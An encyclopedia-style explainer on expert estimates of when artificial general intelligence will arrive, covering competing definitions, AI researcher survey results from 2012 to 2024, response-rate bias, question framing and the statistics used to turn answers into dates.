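# Expert estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

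## What does an estimate of AGI's arrival state?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, but researchers, heads of AI companies and professional forecasters have estimated when it will arrive. Their estimates, which people in the field call timelines, range from "already here" to the next century. Some timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, some from websites where the public posts forecasts and earns points for accuracy, and some from models that extend trends in computing power or measured AI performance. Many others are what one well-known person said in an interview.

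Over about five years, expert estimates of AGI's arrival have moved from the middle of the century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND. The review attributes much of the apparent disagreement to people forecasting different events under one name, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. To tell whether forecasters really disagree, readers need to know which event each one is forecasting and what kind of statement each has made about its timing.

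### A date, a range, or a probability for each year

The simplest estimate is a single year. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" may mean that AGI is almost certain by then, that it is as likely as not, or that 2030 is the most likely year for it to arrive. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that most of the famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them.

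A range is a little better because it shows uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, has given one of thirty to seventy years. But unless the forecaster attaches a probability to the range, a reader cannot know whether AGI in twenty years would be a mild surprise or would prove the estimate wrong. A range also needs a starting date. Thirty to seventy years means 2056 to 2096 if counted from 2026, but 2051 to 2091 if counted from 2021.

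The fullest estimate gives a probability for each year, and these add up to a curve showing the chance that AGI has arrived by any given date. A few points are enough to estimate the curve. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked each for only three pairs of a year and a probability (for instance, the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%). They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

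A probability curve can be reduced to a single year in several ways, and different methods give different years. The invented forecast below puts all the probability on six years to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15% | 15% |
| 2030 | 25% | 40% |
| 2033 | 15% | 55% |
| 2040 | 20% | 75% |
| 2060 | 15% | 90% |
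| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2030. The median, the first year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2033. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, is about 2044. All three describe the same belief, but they differ because the early dates are close together while the late ones are spread over decades. This long tail raises the mean a lot, the median less and the mode not at all. If the last 10% of the probability moves from 2100 to 2200, the mean rises ten years to 2054 and the other two stay the same. If that 10% stands for "never", the forecast has no mean, but its median is still 2033. This is one reason forecasters mostly report medians.

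Ranges need the same care. In the invented forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from 2030 to 2040, and the middle 80% runs from 2029 to 2060. A forecaster could honestly publish either range. If someone reports only "2030" because it is the mode, they leave out that the same forecast gives a 60% chance of that year passing without AGI.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. A member of the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, told a reader that this is partly because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly the further out the model runs, so the remaining uncertainty spreads over more years.

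Newspapers have confused the mode with the median in the same group's forecasts. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had by then already moved his median for that takeoff from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another member of the team, explained that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". When the group later published a new model, four newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old most likely year with a new forecast based on medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong but acknowledges that the group had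 not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In the invented forecast above, the same mistake would produce a three-year "delay" even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers.

### What counts as arrival

An estimate also specifies the event being forecast. Six definitions of that event recur in the forecasts, and only one uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for its current threshold.

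In a survey led by the research group AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets its own threshold for AGI and reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The forecasting site Metaculus runs one question on a "weakly general" system and a harder one on the "first general AI system". An older wording of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the weakly general system AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that robotics could delay the harder milestone. The AI Futures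 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an automated coder, a milestone on the way to AGI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work? | Cost? | Actual deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No, feasibility is enough |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than human workers | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No, feasibility is enough |
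| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | No | Yes, at most five times the cost of the human labour | In part: it must be on sale, but nobody need have adopted it widely |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests, in conversation, language understanding, school mathematics and a video game | No | No limit | No, a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough |
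| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a harder set of tests that includes robotics | Yes, in part | No limit | No |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No | No figure; the company's own preference decides | Yes, inside that company |

HLMI and FAOL both exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. They cover all other work, including physical work. The survey's occupations included surgeon and truck driver, and one of its 39 separate tasks was folding laundry, so a brilliant system without a capable body would meet neither definition.

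The Metaculus tests are much more specific. Under the older wording, a single system must pass for human in conversation, in a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award. It must score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose ambiguous pronouns can be resolved only with common sense. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must also learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. According to the question's text, a typical college-educated person could do all of this. If anyone disputes a claimed success, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

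A list like this is useful because people can check it, but it can fail to measure what they care about. If a system easily passed three of the tests but nobody had tried it on the video game, the question would stay open. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of AGI too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI could do remote office work or help with research well before it qualified. It also considers the definition too loose because nothing in it covers long projects or original scientific insight.

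The automated coder is at the other extreme, defined by a choice that a company would make, with no exam. This ties it closely to economic reality, but an outsider would find it hard to verify because no company is likely to run the experiment. It is also much narrower than AGI. In its charts, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its August 2026 update kept the coder milestone in substance, but the leading AI company now makes the choice.

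Even careful writers blur all of these definitions when they paraphrase them. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also explain HLMI in the words of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires a machine only to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. (The RAND text discloses that language models drafted most of it and that people then checked it.) The Forecasting Research Institute is also slightly inconsistent. Its main text uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard, while a footnote in the same post refers to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The table follows the main text because it spells out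 both of the institute's criteria.

### The bar decides the date

Metaculus is the clearest example, because much the same crowd forecasts both the lower and the higher bar there. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers the lower one. In late October 2025, users' combined estimate was October 2027 for the lower bar and June 2033, more than five years later, for the first general AI system. A newspaper could have reported either date as "when forecasters expect AGI". The middle half of the later forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. This forecast also has a long late tail, since that range starts less than five years before the median and ends twelve years after it.

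Whether an estimate refers to AGI's existence or its deployment can change the date more than the choice of exam does. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That lag shows that the stages can be far apart, but it is a poor guide to how far apart they will be for AGI, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

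Different thresholds for AGI do not explain every gap between estimates. In the 2023 survey, the median years for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and FAOL, which is defined by occupations, were about seventy years apart, even though an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

Claims that AGI already exists depend at least as much on how AGI is defined as on what machines can do. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI has already been achieved. His claim is false by the standard of HLMI or FAOL, because machines can't do all the work of surgeons and electricians better and more cheaply than people. It is at least arguable by a looser standard, such as competent performance across a broad range of office tasks. Nvidia sells the chips that these systems run on, which is another reason to check what Huang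 means by AGI before accepting his claim.

A near-perfect score on one test is evidence about general ability, but it does not settle such a claim by itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the test represents all the work it does not cover.

Some researchers would rather measure AI systems by degree than ask whether they are AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. An arrival date on such a scale depends on which score counts as AGI, so the disagreement over where to set the threshold remains.

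### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Many estimates depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the date. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If a war or a collapse of research funding stopped the work, that would therefore not count against the answers. The survey did not ask how likely such a disruption is, so a reader who wants an unconditional figure has to estimate that chance separately. If the conditional chance of HLMI by some year is 50%, and the reader sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI by that year, the overall chance is 90% of 50%, or 45%. The questions about FAOL did not include the condition.

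The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates that depend on a different condition, and it also estimated how likely that condition is. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The even chance by 2050 applies only within the 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median of 2050. This is rough, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the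 same person.

The panel's question is about when AGI will be judged to have arrived, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects colleagues to dispute its arrival until 2045, should answer 2045.

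## What dates do surveys of AI researchers give?

In December 2024, researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of being feasible by 2042. Eight years earlier, a similar group gave 2061. The 2024 group's date for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 2098. Only about one in ten of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and they did so before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

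### From 2012 to 2024

Surveys of this kind go back at least to 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, which drew 170 replies from the 549 people contacted. They belonged to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

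Their definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one in later surveys. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts. About two thirds of the replies came from the conference-goers, who were presumably already interested in AGI, and only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied. The poll is a fair record of what enthusiasts expected at the time, but a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought.

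Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four rounds of a larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016 and 2022, her team wrote to everyone it could find who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. From 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so any change in the answers should come from a change in respondents' views or in who responded, not from new wording. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable.

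| Survey round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Nearly all of the change in the HLMI date came after 2022. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, by thirteen in the roughly fourteen months to October 2023, and by five in the fourteen months after that. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, describes the whole change as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years simply passed on the calendar, and the other 19 are a change of view. (Portfolio gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues use 2060 but also describe the same forecast as 37 years away, which would make it 2059, so the difference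 is probably rounding.)

The 2023 round followed the launch of ChatGPT, which is the obvious explanation for the thirteen-year jump. The change of sample is a less likely explanation. Grace's team had added four venues, but the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Researchers were also no more likely to feel that their field was speeding up. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, compared with 67% in 2016, when the HLMI date was 2061.

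Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace's team also asks when AI will be able to do tasks such as replicating a machine-learning paper or assembling Lego from instructions, and 32 of these questions were identical in 2022 and 2023. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. The change was small partly because dates that are already near can't move much earlier. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years.

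Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved to later dates, even though the date for machines that can do every task (HLMI) had come forward by 14 years. Respondents do not seem to have based their HLMI estimates on their estimates for separate tasks. The HLMI date seems to reflect a general impression of AI progress, which would also help explain why it moved so far in one eventful year.

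FAOL dates have been less steady. The 2022 date was 28 years later than the 2016 date, and the 2023 date was 48 years earlier than the 2022 date. Fewer people also answer the FAOL question, because Grace's team keeps the survey short by putting most questions to a random part of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Even fewer answered the FAOL question in 2022, when only 738 people took part in the whole survey. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was 56 years in the latest round and remains unexplained.

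Respondents also put some probability on dates much earlier than the even-chance years. People usually quote the 2023 survey for its even-chance HLMI date of 2047, but its respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task (HLMI) by 2027, about four years after the survey. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

Individual answers varied enormously in every round. The margin of error around the group's average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because four times as many people responded. Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing agreement. The respondents had not converged, and their views were so far apart that most of them must turn out to be wrong by a wide margin.

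### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, removed the 23% that came from people it had invited by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580. Removing those responses need not have biased the results, because those people belonged in neither the sample nor the response rate, but the number removed suggests that the address list was rather messy.

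AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time. This appears to conflict with AI Impacts' own previous round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 round is still large for a survey of specialists, so it matters little whether it was the largest.

The age of the answers matters more. Respondents gave them in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before any of the models released in 2025 and 2026 existed. The 2042 date therefore reflects what some AI researchers thought then. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the newest large-survey date because the 2042 figure had not yet been published.

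The date may have kept moving earlier, but two shifts, of thirteen years and then five, are little basis for assuming that it has. A more recent expert estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026, was later than 2042, though the panel surveyed a different group of experts and defined the event differently.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Choosing people by where they publish leaves out some of the best-informed researchers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at frontier companies (those building the most advanced models) are probably underweighted, because these companies have published less and less in the six venues. Researchers at these companies can see unreleased models and internal results that others cannot.

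Including more researchers from AI companies in surveys would probably make the date earlier, though the evidence is indirect. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others from universities including Princeton and Stanford. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at AI development itself, gradually turning from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that and about timelines. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement.

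Twenty-five interviews are far too few to produce a date for the profession, but they help show where researchers disagree. If company researchers take explosive growth more seriously, they are also likely to expect HLMI sooner, and a sample with too few of them will give a later date than the profession as a whole would. The company researchers' date would not necessarily be more accurate. They know more about the latest systems, but people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and employees often have a financial stake in the company's success.

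The sample also has gaps that AI Impacts could measure. In 2023 the team looked up demographic details for a large number of people who had not responded. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In every round from 2016 to 2023, respondents from this group expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America, so a sample with the right share of them would give a somewhat earlier date. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad. Because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, their low response rate cannot have changed the overall results much.

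### The objection to low response rates

Critics of the survey mostly worry that some people's opinions kept them from answering. In January 2024 a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently. The commenter was sceptical of any survey with a response rate as low as 15% where this kind of selection was likely.

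An example shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose that 15% of those invited responded and that half of them expect HLMI by a certain year. Those respondents make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share of invitees who expect HLMI by then could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do. Confidence in the result therefore has to come from evidence about who responded and why.

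Grace first replied, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, that the response rate was not low. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more people tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate for those sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A 2024 University College London survey of AI researchers that recruited similarly had a response rate of 4%.

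This is a good answer to the charge of sloppiness but does little to address bias, because a 15% response rate could still skew the results even if other surveys have the same problem. The response rate has also fallen in every round, to 10% in the one that produced the 2042 date, so each new result depends more on the assumption that the people who didn't respond are similar to those who did.

Grace's other arguments are better because they concern the likely causes of bias. Her invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. Her team paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders, which should have brought in some people with no special interest in the subject. People who disliked the questions about risk would probably have quit when they reached them, but about 95% of those who started the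 2023 survey finished it.

She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety researchers would surely have chosen that answer.

Because AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities, we can estimate how much such a group could move the date. If all of the 10.3% gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047, an invented and rather extreme figure, and the whole sample averaged 50%, removing them would lower the average for that year to about 47%. The even-chance date would become somewhat later, but it would not return to 2060. So an excess of safety enthusiasts does not plausibly explain the dates.

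The FAQ's most direct test, however, is about risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of such machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as the full sample. That is strong evidence that people worried about AI did not produce the 5% figure, but it doesn't necessarily apply to dates. Someone who thinks HLMI is centuries away might skip the survey as pointless without having any strong view about risk.

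There is little direct evidence on such people. In 2024, AI Impacts gave those who declined a link to quickly explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as more advocacy for slowing AI down.

A better design would take a smaller random sample and try harder to get everyone in it to respond. One critic proposed inviting about 4,000 people and offering each $100 or so, which might cost no more in payments than the 2023 survey did. Grace herself suggests something similar, paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring how their answers differ. If the extra people who took part for the higher fee gave the same dates as everyone else, the objection would be much weaker. Until someone tries this, the AI Impacts dates are reasonable evidence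 of what publishing AI researchers think, and better evidence than any other survey of that population provides, but nobody has measured the error in them.

Even with a better response rate, the survey's dates would call for caution, because in 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that people with an ideological interest in the question did not flood the survey. But it also means that most respondents, though they know AI research well, were guessing about the timing.

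### Smaller and more selective groups

People who think about AGI for a living give earlier dates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees before the event for the date by which AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033 and the mean was 2034. The mean is so close to the median that few of them can have given very late dates, since a single answer of 2100 would raise the mean by about a year.

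That is nine years earlier than the AI Impacts date, but the two groups were answering different questions, 14 months apart. "AGI" is usually an easier target than HLMI, and the safety leaders had seen another year of new models. Selection must also explain part of the gap. People who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to make AI safety their career, and most of those who did so anyway would not have been invited to the summit. The survey is good evidence of what AI safety leaders believe, which matters because they influence policy and funding, but it can't show what AI researchers believe. The answers were close together, but that is weak evidence that they are right, since people in one community read each other's work and talk to each other.

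Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey that reached 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. The survey was designed to study their attitudes to AI and compare these with the public's, so despite its size it doesn't help estimate when AGI will arrive.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI. This is good evidence against the claim that experts agree on scaling. It is much weaker evidence for a late date, because it concerns method rather than timing. A researcher may think that AGI needs a new idea and still expect somebody to have that idea within three years.

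Some researchers evidently do think this way. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. The results, as given in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, were:

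| When will AGI exist? | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 66.0% |

Another 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI in three to five years, roughly between 2029 and 2031. That is more than a decade earlier than the AI Impacts date.

In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Of the 103 respondents, 68 believed that AGI already existed or would within five years, and 54 believed that it needed a breakthrough. Those add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have said both. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, though a few may believe it has already happened.

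The Cybernews poll has one clear advantage over the AI Impacts survey because its respondents had seen the models of 2025 and 2026. But its sample is small, and respondents chose to take part in an online poll about AI. Even if the 103 people had been drawn at random, the 22.3% who say that AGI exists would carry a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The poll's definition of AGI is also much looser than HLMI, since it doesn't mention physical work or cost and requires a wide range of tasks rather than all of them. A researcher could consistently tell Cybernews that AGI is already here and tell AI Impacts that HLMI is twenty years away. The poll therefore shows that by October 2026 a noticeable minority of published researchers would say AGI already exists, at least under a generous definition, but not that the typical researcher's date has moved a decade earlier since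 December 2024.

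## How far do wording and statistics move the date?

The wording of the questions moves the AI Impacts date by decades, while most of the statistical choices used to turn the answers into a date matter little. In the 2023 survey, the even-chance year was 2047 when Grace's team asked about tasks and 2116 when it asked about jobs. Among people asked about tasks, it was 2040 for those asked for a year and 2057 for those asked for a probability. Changing the type of curve used to represent each person's answers hardly moved the date.

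### Every task, but not every job

Grace and colleagues accept that once HLMI (every task) is achieved, FAOL (every occupation) should already have arrived or be close. Yet the combined answers have put FAOL much later than HLMI in every survey round, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

This gap is already there in the raw answers, so the statistics did not create it. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which lists what respondents typed in. The table gives the median answer to each question.

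| What Grace's team asked in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents were assigned their questions at random, so those who answered about jobs should not have been more sceptical to begin with. The questions themselves must have caused the difference, though Grace's team has not established how. For the 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports only that the different definitions and wording may partly explain it.

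The simplest explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers. A researcher who reads "every task" may think of things like translating a text or writing a program, which AI systems already do or nearly do. "Every occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a plumber at work, including the awkward parts of the job that nobody would list as a task. Both definitions cover those parts, but people answering a long questionnaire don't necessarily work through what a definition implies.

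The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Grace's team then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to date that too. Someone who has just given 2120 for the hardest job they can think of can hardly give 2050 for all jobs. Nobody asked the HLMI group to think of the hardest task. If this caused the gap, it could be that the HLMI answers are too early because the respondents never considered the difficult cases, not that the FAOL answers are too late.

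Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. That assumption should make HLMI look somewhat nearer, but it can't explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. On average, respondents gave HLMI about a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL 12%. For the assumption alone to account for this difference, they would have to think a disruption big enough to halt progress was about 65% likely within those 20 years, which very few AI researchers can believe.

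Some respondents may have been thinking about adoption as well as feasibility, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in a published review, and a researcher spending a few seconds on the question could easily have made it too. This is a plausible partial explanation, but it requires many people to have ignored an explicit instruction.

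A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI date. Grace's team asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This suggests, but only weakly, that the FAOL answers are the outliers, because human level in one research area is an easier target than human level in every task, and the projection didn't account for any acceleration.

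Grace's team could easily test most of these explanations by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the series of questions before it, and others the HLMI question without the assumption about science. Until it does, there is no good reason to treat either date as what AI researchers "really" think.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The upper and lower halves of the table come from two ways of asking about timing. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents see a probability and give a year ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"). In the fixed-years framing, they see a year and give a probability ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). Grace's team randomly assigned each person one format for the whole survey.

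As a group, the respondents gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities, although a consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. The median person asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median person asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from five years when people were asked for years to ten when they were asked for probabilities. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves and averaged them, the time to a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second.

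The effect also appears in forecasts about ordinary jobs. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043.

One plausible reason is that people asked for a year have to name one, however distant, even if they doubt that machines will ever do everything. In the fixed-years format, they can write 0% in every box. People with no firm view may also give a small probability for almost any date, simply because the event sounds extreme. Neither explanation shows that one format is the correct one.

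Grace and colleagues sensibly use both question formats and combine the answers, so their published date of 2047 is a compromise between 2040 and 2057. Taken separately, the two halves of the sample would have produced dates 17 years apart solely because of the form of the question. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

### From three answers to one curve

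Suppose that someone gives HLMI a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. These are only three points, and Grace's team needs a chance for every year, partly because the two formats asked about different things and can only be combined as whole curves. It therefore assumes that the person's belief follows a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the shape of a gamma curve, which is enough to pass through two of the points but usually not all three. The team chooses the curve that makes the squared misses add up to the smallest total:

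(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here each p is a probability from the respondent's answers and each q is the probability on the fitted curve at the same date.

Adamczewski objects to this step because the formula treats a miss of five percentage points the same anywhere on the probability scale. Moving from 50% to 55% is a small change, but moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from about one in seventeen to one in a hundred. As a result, the fitting sometimes matches two points exactly and ignores the third. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski informally estimates that the fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers.

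He tried a different formula (log loss, which heavily penalises a curve for giving a probability near 0% or 100% where the respondent did not), several other families of curve, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much. His own curves are proprietary and he presumably wanted them to matter, so his report that they barely do is fairly convincing. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst misses were always at the 10% or 90% point rather than in the middle.

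### From many curves to one date

Researchers must also choose how to combine the experts' curves. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each year and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. They could have used the median probability for each year instead.

The mean and median of the same forecasts can differ substantially. If three hypothetical forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 20%, the mean is about 47% and the median is 30%.

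| Chance by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| 2045 | 95% | 40% | 25% | 53% | 40% |
| 2050 | 97% | 50% | 30% | 59% | 50% |

The mean of the three forecasts passes 50% between 2042 and 2043, and the median reaches it in 2050, so the choice between them moves the date by about seven years. Forecaster A's confidence makes the mean reach 50% sooner but doesn't affect the median, which matches B's forecast throughout. With two confident forecasters and one doubter, the mean would give the later date.

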